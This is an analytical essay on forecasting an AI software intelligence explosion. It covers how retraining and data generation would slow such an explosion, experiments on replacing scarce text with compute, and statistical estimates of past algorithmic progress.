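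For the second step, the laboratory uses one further doubling of training efficiency to shorten training rather than to train a more capable model. It trains an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes half the time on the same chips. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, or after two instead of one in a very aggressive scenario.

The change from five to six doublings makes the explosion about 20% longer. If the first doubling takes a month and the later ones shrink at a steady rate, software in the model reaches infinity after 7.7 months with five doublings and 9.2 months with six. In reality, some physical limit would stop it sooner. Retraining slows the most extreme forecasts most, proportionally. In the aggressive scenario, it increases the time from 2 months to 3.4, or by about 70%.

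The argument assumes that a laboratory can always turn a saving in compute into a shorter run. This is straightforward if the new method needs half as many training steps. If it needs the same number of steps but less compute for each, the laboratory has to run each step faster, and latency limits how much faster it can go. Davidson says that if developers cannot parallelise training enough, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

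Eth and Davidson model the same problem as a series of training runs, each shorter than the last by a fixed proportion. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, the total never exceeds 20 months, however many runs there are. At 75%, the limit is eight months. They suggest that a laboratory with a 30-fold efficiency gain could cut its runs to a third of their length and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve capability. But an explosion then requires both that r exceeds 1 and that runs keep getting shorter, and they acknowledge that these conditions might be incompatible.

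When *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* adds the extra doubling to its simulation, none of the four headline probabilities changes by more than two percentage points. A small effect is to be expected, since many of the simulated explosions accelerate slowly, and one more doubling makes little difference to a laboratory that already needs 20. The adjustment also makes slowdowns milder, because the laboratory can return to longer training runs when progress slows.

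### A first run of 100 days

Davidson got much longer delays from two spreadsheets. Both begin when AI has just taken over all AI research, after a 100-day training run of 10²⁹ FLOP. At the start, software efficiency doubles about once a month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. In one spreadsheet, all the compute goes to research and every improvement takes effect immediately. In the other, half the compute is used to search for better algorithms and half to keep training the model, and the AI researchers become more productive only as they accumulate effective training compute.

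This total rises slowly at first because it already contains 100 days of training. After 60 days with half the chips, it would stand at 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP if training methods had not improved at all. With the improvements, the spreadsheet gives 1.6 × 10²⁹. It reaches 2.5 × 10²⁹ after 100 days and 1.3 × 10³⁰ after 200. (Davidson's text describes the gain after 200 days as a hundredfold, but his own figures make it thirteenfold.)

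The table shows how long software takes to reach infinity for different speeds of acceleration. The values of r in the first row follow from r/(r − 1).

| r | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software doublings needed to double the pace | 4.3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| First doubling of software, with research labour held fixed (months) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Explosion without retraining (months) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.3 |
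| Explosion with retraining, first run of 100 days (months) | 27 | 16 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Explosion with retraining, first run of 30 days (months) | 16 | 10 | not given | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion about three times as long if the first run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30 days. The last column exaggerates the effect of a high r, because that case also starts at a faster pace.

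If the first training run takes 100 days, an explosion takes ten months even if r is 2, the top of the range that Eth and Davidson give for constant hardware. Davidson therefore considers an explosion in under ten months unlikely unless training runs have become shorter by the time automation arrives, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. If the first run takes 30 days, an explosion takes ten months with an r of 1.5, so the length of training runs when automation arrives matters about as much as whether r is 1.5 or 2.

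The 20% and factor-of-three estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about what happens before automation. In the two-step argument, the laboratory halves its training time whenever the pace of research doubles, so a 100-day run has already fallen to ten days by the time research is ten times as fast as in 2025. In the spreadsheet, the run still takes 100 days at that speed, which fits a world where full automation arrives suddenly, while the laboratory still relies on long runs. If automation is gradual, the smaller delay is more plausible, because laboratories choose how long to train. Eth and Davidson point out that fast progress makes a model obsolete sooner, which gives developers a reason to finish earlier.

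Despite the note's title, the spreadsheet also makes the lenient assumption that the laboratory keeps training one model, so all earlier training still counts. A model with a fundamentally new design might inherit little or nothing from its predecessor. Ege Erdil made a version in which the laboratory has to train each new model from scratch, but Davidson mentions it without reporting its results. That version should produce a longer explosion, because each new run discards earlier training.

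### Data generation as a third step

Davidson's note has no term for data, although the training it describes would require a lot of it. The initial run needs 580 trillion tokens, as calculated earlier for 10²⁹ FLOP. If the model stays the same size, training it for another 16 months on half the chips would require about 1,400 trillion more. A laboratory could supply some of these tokens by repeating old text, but AI systems would probably have to write much of the rest.

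*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* does not model how AI systems generate synthetic data. But it does say that its assumption about the payoff from extra effective compute is "arguably" aggressive, because developers may have to spend significant compute on high-quality data, which they did not need to do in the past. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports guesses that data generation already takes around 20% of AI companies' compute.

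Spending a fixed 20% of chips on generating data does little by itself to slow a software intelligence explosion. Research and training take about 25% longer on the remaining 80%, but they accelerate just as before. The slowdown would be larger if data generation did not speed up along with them.

Suppose that each generation of models requires research, then data generation, then training. To double the pace, the laboratory now has to halve the time that each step takes. If every dataset requires the same amount of work, the software doubling that the laboratory sets aside for faster training may also halve the time for data generation, because software that trains an equally capable model with half the compute may also run that model with half the compute. In that case, the pace still doubles after six software doublings. If the gain speeds up only training, the laboratory needs a seventh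 doubling for data generation.

Better models may also need data that takes more compute to produce, for example because each useful example requires longer deliberation or more failed attempts. Suppose the compute needed for a dataset rises by 15% with every doubling of software that goes into capability. It then doubles over the five doublings that speed up research. The laboratory must sacrifice two more doublings, one to cancel this increase and one to halve the retraining time, for a total of seven. If the compute needed instead doubles with each capability doubling, the laboratory must sacrifice six, for a total of eleven. Progress still accelerates, but only as sharply as it would with an r of 1.1 and no retraining.

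Rising costs alone do not stop the acceleration, as long as they rise at a steady rate and better software can offset them. Delays that software cannot shorten are a harder limit. Some of the delay in generating data comes from computing steps that must run in sequence. At ten words per second, the speed that Eth and Davidson give for a single copy of a language model, a million-word attempt at a task takes 28 hours, however many chips the laboratory owns. Faster software reduces that delay, but not the wait for a customer to reply or a factory trial to finish.

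The next table compares four cases using purely illustrative numbers. Research and training each take two months in the first cycle and three-quarters as long in every later one. Each cycle raises capability by the same amount. If the laboratory needs to generate data, this takes one month in the first cycle.

| | No data step | Data step shortens by a quarter each cycle | Data step always takes a month | Data step lengthens by a quarter each cycle |
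|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle (months) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fifth cycle (months) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Tenth cycle (months) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 7.8 |
| All ten cycles (months) | 15.1 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 48.4 |

If the data step shortens at the same rate as the others, the whole process takes 25% longer but accelerates just as sharply. Forethought published a similar view in 2026, that making its own data would slow an automated laboratory at each step without preventing acceleration. If the data step always takes a month, the cycle can never be shorter than that, and capability eventually grows at a steady rate. In the last case, the cycle shortens until the fourth generation and then gets longer. This could happen if each generation had to learn from longer projects than the one before. Someone watching the first four cycles would see progress accelerating and might expect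 that to continue, but the next cycle would be slower.

Laboratories can also overlap the steps. Davidson notes that research continues while a model trains, and in reinforcement learning a model produces its own training data during the run. With complete overlap, a cycle lasts as long as its slowest step, although the steps still share the chips. A one-month data step then causes no delay in the first three cycles. From the fourth cycle on, research and training each take less than a month, so the data step determines how long each cycle lasts.

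Which case applies depends on what the model is learning. An automated AI researcher can test a training method on a small model, and it gets the result sooner as training becomes more efficient. Much of the data for AI research should therefore fall in the second column. Data on the outcomes of building projects and drug trials belong in the third or fourth. A learning algorithm that needs fewer examples would help in every case, because the laboratory would have less data to generate or wait for, and less to train on.

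## Experiments on replacing fresh data with compute

A laboratory that runs out of fresh text can still use its chips to train on its existing text repeatedly, train many models on it, or have a model rewrite it. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats these methods as competing ways to use compute once natural text has run out.

Researchers can measure how easily compute replaces data inside a single training run. They fix the text, raise the compute, and work out how much fresh text an ordinary run would need to reach the same loss. If 200 million tokens do the work of 600 million, the data multiplier is three. (Most papers call this data efficiency.)

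### Extraction, copying and checking

Extra compute can raise the multiplier in three ways, which forecasts easily confuse.

Extraction means learning more from the same text. The information was there all along, but one pass of ordinary training misses some of it.

Copying means training a model on text that a stronger model wrote. The weaker model learns things that its other training data didn't contain, but the stronger model needed data containing them for its own training, so compute only seems to have replaced data.

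In checking, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and something outside the model, such as a proof checker or a laboratory test, identifies the successes. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, learning which one provides about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100) of information the model did not have.

The developer of the world's best model has no stronger model to copy, so it can improve its model only through extraction and checking. Gains from copying are evidence of how fast other developers can catch up.

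Extraction also has a limit. A theorem called the data processing inequality shows that no amount of computation on a text can add information about the world the text describes. The theorem doesn't show how far ordinary training falls short of that limit.

### Repeated text

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text, with 1 to 16 passes and 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter. They compared the repeated runs with single passes over fresh text and defined the value of a repeated token as

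η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

U is the number of unique tokens, D is the total number of tokens including repeats, and U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that gives the same loss. If two passes over a billion tokens match 1.9 billion fresh ones, η is 0.9.

With two passes, η was between 0.87 and 1.02, so the second pass was almost as good as fresh text. With eight passes, it was about 0.65 at 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or negative at five. The number of passes at which η falls to one half is roughly

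2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

Repeated passes are worth, on average, half as much as fresh data at about five passes when training on 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten passes when training on 300, almost regardless of model size. Five passes are then worth about as much as one pass over three times as much unique text (1 + 4 × ½), and ten are worth about as much as one pass over 5.5 times as much.

Past that point, extra compute soon makes the model worse. With 0.5 billion unique tokens, the fitted curve reaches its lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, which takes about 35 times the compute of a single pass under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Within the tested range, any compute beyond that raises the loss, whether it goes to size or to passes. The best number of passes over a fixed text also fell as models grew, from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion.

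An older and more generous estimate comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. They replaced the token count in the Chinchilla formula with an effective count:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes over a dataset are worth 3.7 times its size in fresh data, and sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times. The value never exceeds 16 times, however many passes are made. In one test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than when the same model was trained on 178 billion fresh tokens.

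This formula cannot represent harm from repetition, since D′ never falls as R rises. Muennighoff and colleagues noted that it badly underestimated the loss of runs that went wrong midway, such as those with 44 passes. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, about a quarter of the repeated runs that had a suitable comparison did worse than one pass over the same text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) therefore adds a separate penalty for overfitting, which grows more than proportionally with the ratio of model size to unique text.

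Both estimates matter for the stock of 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues calculated, because it already includes a multiplier of up to five for repetition. A forecaster who multiplies it again counts the same gain twice. If a quarter of the 510 trillion raw tokens on the indexed web are usable, the example run of 10²⁹ FLOP needs four and a half passes over them to reach its 580 trillion training tokens. That is close to the point where a repeated token is worth half a fresh one. By that measure, the run's training tokens would be worth about 350 trillion fresh ones.

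### Fixed text and unlimited compute

Repeating data harms a model mainly because the model memorises the repeated text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Developers can discourage this with regularisation. The most common kind, weight decay, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, used much stronger weight decay than usual, then added a second training objective of predicting the next token with random input tokens hidden. Their models had 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens. Hiding tokens helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data, on top of the gain from weight decay. It helped larger models more, lowering the loss by 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the largest.

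Much larger multipliers come from the Slowrun contest, which gives entrants 100 million tokens and no limit on compute. *q0* (2026) reports multipliers of 12 to 13 after 256 passes. But its baseline reaches 10 on the same scale, so the new methods add only 20% to 29%. Multipliers depend heavily on how good the ordinary run is.

These studies build on *Pre-training under infinite compute*, in which Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and tested how low the loss could go. With standard settings, the loss got no lower than 3.75, because more passes over the text or more parameters led to overfitting. The best weight decay for their larger models was about 30 times the usual value. With that setting, the loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

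Next they trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions. Such an ensemble does better than one large model, perhaps because each member picks up different features of the text. The table gives the multipliers relative to the standard recipe, which already uses the best number of passes.

| Recipe | Data multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 | measured |
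| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 2.29 | extrapolated |
| Ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 | measured |
| Ensemble with unlimited size and number of members | 5.17 | extrapolated |

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single model can learn to imitate it. The team trained one 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an eight-model ensemble, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Even the output of a single model helped a new model of the same size, provided the team mixed it with the real text. Every model involved learned from the same 200 million tokens, so all of these gains come from extracting more from existing data.

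Kim and colleagues report a multiplier of 17.5 for a related task, further training of an existing model on mathematics. Eight models that saw 4 billion tokens beat one that saw 73 billion. Some of that gain came from correcting poor settings, because a smaller batch size alone raised the average score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. (The ensemble scored 40.6%.)

The extrapolated multiplier of 5.17 may be the most informative number for a forecaster, because it estimates the gain from unlimited compute with a given recipe. Experiments with 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens suggest that the multiplier stays about the same as the amount of text grows. If so, the elasticity of substitution between compute and text is below 1, because even unlimited compute can replace only four-fifths of the text. Under the rule of 20, a fivefold multiplier would postpone a shortage by 2.3 years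 if training compute grows fourfold a year, or by 3.4 years if it grows 2.6-fold.

Better training recipes can raise the limit again. This is the "data-augmenting" progress that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, and it requires new ideas as well as more chips.

Time is a further constraint. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 3 billion tokens, finds that reaching the best result possible with unlimited compute can take a prohibitive number of training steps. The steps must run one after another, so buying more chips does not remove the delay. In a takeoff lasting months, a laboratory might have enough compute to replace some of its data but not enough time. Ensembles are less affected because their members can train in parallel.

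### Diffusion models

A standard language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model hides a random share of the tokens in a passage and predicts them from the remaining tokens on either side. The model therefore has different tokens to predict on each pass over a text, which should make repetition more useful.

This looked like a large advantage in 2025, but 2026 experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that it arose mostly because the standard models were weakly regularised. The table shows the loss for models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens.

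| | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion model | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the right-hand column does not show that the standard model is better. The two types of model were also comparable at 140 million and 664 million parameters.

The claim that diffusion models have an advantage came from work such as *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, with a total budget of about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 150 passes over the data. It overtook a standard model trained with matching settings. They also reported that adding noise to a standard model's inputs or parameters improved it, but not enough to match the diffusion model.

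*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It attributes diffusion models' advantage mainly to hiding tokens, and finds that standard models do as well or better with enough regularisation. Xu and colleagues agree, but they used a hundredth as much unique text as Ni and colleagues, so diffusion could still have an advantage at larger scale. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) cites an estimate that diffusion models need up to 16 times as much compute as standard models when they see each text only once.

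On present evidence, forecasters should treat diffusion as another form of regularisation. Multiplying its gain by the 5.17-fold gain from weight decay and ensembles would probably count much of the improvement twice.

### Rewritten text

A model can also turn a web page into a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers, and the developer can train on both versions. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, counted the cost of the rewriting, which earlier scaling studies had left out:

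C = 6 × N × D + 4 × N_r × R × D

N_r is the rewriter's parameter count, and R is now the share of training tokens that are rewrites. The rewriter uses two operations per parameter to read each token and two to write its replacement. If the rewriter is as large as the model being trained, a rewritten token takes ten operations per parameter instead of six.

Their experiment with scarce data comes close to pure extraction. They took 5 billion tokens of educational web text and trained target models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. Each rewriter was the same size as its target and learned from the same text. The only outside help was the choice of four formats, a model that judged which version of the rewriter to use, and 1,000 sample rewrites from a stronger model, GLM-5.2, used to train the rewriters to follow instructions.

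With repetition alone, loss began to rise after a compute budget of three passes. At every model size, adding rewrites gave a lower loss than the best run on natural text. The best share of rewrites for the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 13% at a budget of three passes to 71% at 24. Rewrites helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but plain repetition was better for question answering at budgets of up to six passes.

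This is the best evidence here that a frontier developer could gain from rewriting its own data, because the models trained on the rewritten text outperformed the models that rewrote it. But the repetition baseline may be too weak. Repetition alone stopped helping after three passes, while the strongly regularised models of Kim and colleagues benefited from 8 to 16, although on less text. Better regularisation might therefore reduce the advantage of rewriting, as it did for diffusion.

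In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million real tokens plus up to 32 rewrites of each document, and compared it with a strongly regularised baseline. The rewrites lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, a data multiplier of 1.48, before the gain levelled off. Joining all versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised the multiplier to 1.64, and inserting written reasoning between the parts of a document raised it to 1.80.

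Copying is the problem here because the rewriter, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was much more capable than the student. The team argues that copying does not explain the whole gain. A student about five times as large gained more from the same rewriter, although copying should help a stronger student less. The team also cites work in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved on a factual task by training on its own rewrites. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how much of the 1.80 would remain if the rewriter had been trained only on the 200 million tokens.

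The group's closest test of that was to train a model on its own unprompted output. This helps a single model but gives almost no further gain to a large ensemble, whose estimated best loss is 3.32 with the method and 3.31 without it. The rewrites from Llama lowered the estimated best loss by at least 0.12, so they added something that ensembling alone could not.

Roberts and colleagues also ran an experiment in which copying was clearly possible. They had plenty of natural text and took rewrites from SmolLM2-1.7B, a model trained with about ten times as much compute as their largest run. That run, with 22 billion parameters and 10²² FLOP, did best when 32% of its tokens were rewrites. Its average error with that mix was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 when trained on natural text alone. The rewriter's average error was lower, at 0.972, though the run beat it on 10 of 16 kinds of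 text.

A third of the average improvement came from one of the 16, programming languages, where the error fell from 1.106 to 0.694. The rewriter's training data included large collections of code, while the natural text contained little. On Wikipedia articles, the error fell only from 0.726 to 0.716. A developer who already had the code would not get most of this multiplier.

The scaling studies from 2025 used rewriters stronger than the models they trained, so they don't isolate extraction either. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared synthetic text, natural text and mixtures of the two. Rewrites alone were no better than ordinary web text, and generated textbooks alone were clearly worse, but each worked better when mixed with natural text. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) studied mathematics text that, according to Roberts and colleagues,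 came from a model with 123 billion parameters. Models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters trained on this text gained little after about 300 billion tokens. Forecasters can't assume that every generated token is worth as much as a fresh one, even when a very capable model writes it.

### Model collapse and the role of checking

If each generation of models learns only from the previous one's output, errors build up, which researchers call model collapse. Rare material disappears first, and later the output narrows until it no longer resembles the original data, according to a 2024 account by Shumailov and colleagues summarised in *Context Collapse* (2026). *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data.

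In a 2024 reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that developers can avoid model collapse by adding synthetic data to real data instead of replacing the real data. The experiments above fit this view, since the successful recipes kept the real text in the mixture. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reaches a similar result for a simplified mathematical model, where keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. The dispute is not entirely settled, because another theoretical result, which *Context Collapse* also describes, implies that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

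A laboratory can keep its archive of human text, so model collapse is a weak reason to forecast a halt in AI progress. But avoiding collapse only keeps models from getting worse. To improve them beyond what they can learn from existing human text, synthetic data has to carry new information, and checking the data is one way to add it.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a system that, in each round, generates many candidate questions, selects some, and obtains answers from a "strong verified labeler". It then retrains the original base model on all the verified data so far. The gain comes from checking if the labeller is a program that tests answers, but much of it may come from copying if the labeller is a more capable model. The same question about the source of the gain arises when models train on tasks they generate themselves.

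Even genuine checks differ in what they add. A proof checker identifies which of a model's arguments follow from the axioms, which more computation could in principle have established, while a laboratory test adds a fact about the world that no amount of computation on existing text could supply.

### From small experiments to frontier runs

These experiments used between 100 million and 178 billion unique tokens, and most used fewer than 10 billion. The usable web is several orders of magnitude larger. The experiments also differ in how much spare compute they assume. The table compares each run's compute with the compute needed for one pass over the same unique text under the rule of 20. The ensemble's figure assumes 16 passes per member, in line with the team's rule of thumb, and the last two rows assume 128 trillion usable tokens.

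| Run | Unique tokens | Compute relative to one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss in the fitted curve of Chai and Xiong | 0.5 billion | 35 times |
| Rewriting with 3 billion parameters, Roberts and colleagues | 5 billion | up to 290 times |
| Diffusion model for Python, Ni and colleagues | 10 billion | 510 times |
| Five-model ensemble, Kim and colleagues | 200 million | 11,000 times |
| Example run of 10²⁹ FLOP | 128 trillion | 20 times |
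| Run of 10³³ FLOP | 128 trillion | 200,000 times |

A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would have too little spare compute to copy the ensemble experiment, so there is no basis for expecting a multiplier near 5. Its 20-fold surplus is within the range where ordinary repetition still helped small models. A run of 10³³ FLOP, the physical compute worked out earlier for full automation in Davidson's simulation, has a larger surplus than any experiment in the table. Forecasts of text-only training at that scale therefore assume, without experimental support, that compute can replace fresh data.

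Curves fitted to small datasets can't be extrapolated reliably to much larger ones. With strong regularisation and unlimited model size, Xu and colleagues' curve gives a loss of 3.06 at 200 million tokens, and Kim and colleagues estimate 3.43. These losses are not strictly comparable, but they differ by only about 11%. At 100 trillion tokens, Xu and colleagues' curve gives 0.84, while Kim and colleagues' curve never falls below about 1.9. Small differences in a few early points and in the choice of formula lead to predictions that differ by more than a factor of two.

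Shorter extrapolations are also risky. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared repetition with paraphrase in models of up to 600 million parameters, and its fit implied that paraphrase would stop helping beyond 7 billion. A few months later, Roberts and colleagues found a gain from rewriting at 22 billion. Their rewriter brought in outside knowledge, so the result does not cleanly refute the prediction, but it does show that the predicted limit does not apply to rewriting in general.

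Loss is also an incomplete measure of the abilities that timeline forecasts are about. Xu and colleagues' largest models scored 45% and 55% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where guessing gives 50%. Results from models this weak cannot show whether using old text better would help an AI system run a research project. All of these methods also start from existing text, so they add little information about skills that nobody wrote down.

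## Statistical studies of how much past progress came from better data

Most takeoff models attribute past software progress to research, but the measured rates also include gains from better data. If those gains came from buying text, or from filtering a web archive, which can improve the data only so much, adding researchers would not be enough to repeat them.

### How researchers estimate software progress

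Researchers infer software progress from lists of released models. For each model they need the training compute, a capability score and the release date. Developers often keep the compute secret, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to cover many years, so the lists are short.

One method is to pick a capability level, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the requirement fell. Because few models fit this description, a single pair can produce an absurd rate. Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which appeared about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If the requirement fell that much every month, it would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

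The other method fits one equation to all the models at once. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, capability rises by k for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and by a further Δb each year if compute stays the same. The yearly gain in efficiency is then

e^(Δb/k)

With values from Meta's first LLaMA models, k is 0.18 and Δb is 0.30, which gives an annual gain of about 5-fold. If k were half as large, the same Δb would give an annual gain of 28-fold. A modest error in k, which measures how much models gain from compute, therefore changes the estimate of software progress a lot.

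Such equations usually also assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist who worked with Cunningham, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate of progress might be as little as a ninth of the estimate in one of Ho's papers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) drops the assumption and gives each firm its own term. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, scaling alone accounts for more than all of the improvement on MMLU. Among the smallest models that reach a fixed, low score, firm-specific factors and progress shared by all firms contributed about equally. Firm-specific factors would include both a firm's private data and its unpublished methods, so this approach doesn't isolate data either.

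Cunningham and colleagues take their threefold yearly gain from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho's review lists it alongside later estimates, including two from 2025 by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and by Aaron Scher.

| Estimate | Training covered | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | pretraining | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
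| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | mostly pretraining | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | mostly pretraining | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| Scher, overall judgement | mostly pretraining | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho's own best guess in 2026 | all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's guess is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because he tries to include later stages, such as training models to reason before they answer. He has little public data on those stages and says his guess might change from one day to the next. He trusts his general conclusion that efficiency improves severalfold each year more than any particular figure.

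### Whether Ho and colleagues found data-saving progress

Ho and colleagues analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predicted Wikipedia articles and another standard collection of text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed fell 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. The physical compute used for training grew about a million-fold over the same period, and the team attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets.

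To obtain the rate, they changed the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each token becomes more valuable over time:

L = A/(N × e^(nt))^α + B/(D × e^(dt))^β

Here t is time in years, n is the growth rate of a parameter's value and d is the growth rate of a token's value. They left out E because they could not determine it from their data. Their fitted coefficients imply that d is about 0.9 and n about 0.06, so a token became 2.5 times as valuable each year and a parameter only 6% more valuable. Multiplying these yearly gains gives a combined gain of 2.6 times a year, close to their headline rate.

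On these figures, more than 90% of software progress came from getting more out of each token. Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper for the view that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", which would imply that data will not become a bottleneck. The arithmetic would support them if the split were reliable, because the value of each token would grow 2.5-fold a year, while fourfold yearly growth in compute implies that demand for tokens only doubles.

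But the split between tokens and parameters is not reliable. Neither growth rate is statistically significant at the usual level, although their combined effect is. A fit that credits more progress to tokens credits less to parameters. When the team added a separate term for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, the fitted coefficients implied that each year tokens became 6.7 times as valuable and parameters lost about a third of their value.

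The team tested predictive accuracy by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the rest. These tests show the same weakness.

| Version of the equation | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens both gain value | 0.0486 |
| Only tokens gain value | 0.0487 |
| Only parameters gain value | 0.0492 |
| Neither gains value | 0.0631 |

The evidence for software progress is strong, since leaving it out of the statistical model raises the prediction error by about 30%. But the model predicts almost equally well whether the progress is treated as saving data or saving parameters. Ho himself now calls the finding about data efficiency "pretty weak evidence", because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it.

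Even a precise split would not show whether a token gained value because a new algorithm learned more from the same text or because the developer chose better text. Ho and colleagues state that their model cannot separate these two causes. In an example from their appendix, which used one reimplementation of a small GPT-3 model, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a training set of fixed size cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 8.27 to 5.59. The team estimates that a year of software progress cuts perplexity by about 10%, so this change equaled nearly four years of progress. They expect the effect to distort only a few models in their dataset, such as GPT-2, because most later developers included Wikipedia.

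Cunningham and colleagues therefore infer too much from the paper. If the gain came from better text, continuing the trend would require further improvements in data.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from individual innovations. They replaced a small transformer's modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM (the leading earlier design) to the transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9 times. This is less than the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements overlap.

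The team then included published estimates for innovations they had not tested: a factor of 3 for better datasets, about 1.6 for dividing text into tokens more efficiently, and 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. The total was still only a factor of about 76.

The researchers found the missing gains when they compared networks of different sizes. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and got a factor of 352. Correcting the balance between parameters and tokens, as Hoffmann and colleagues did in 2022, contributes a further factor of 3.7, which also grows with scale.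 The remaining innovations contribute a factor of 2.6.

The product is about 3,360. The first version of the paper gave 6,930, which many online discussions still use. In both versions, gains that depend on scale make up nearly 90% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The factor of 352 is extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments, which stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gains they could account for, so this general pattern is better supported than the total.

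Scale dependence also makes the yearly rate hard to interpret. If a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer once and then only buys more chips, its efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because each larger model benefits more from the same design. But it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the improvement against that baseline is 0% a year. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend into a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips would count gains that require larger training runs and so cannot occur there. Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely for this reason, but he notes that the argument applies less clearly to gains from better data.

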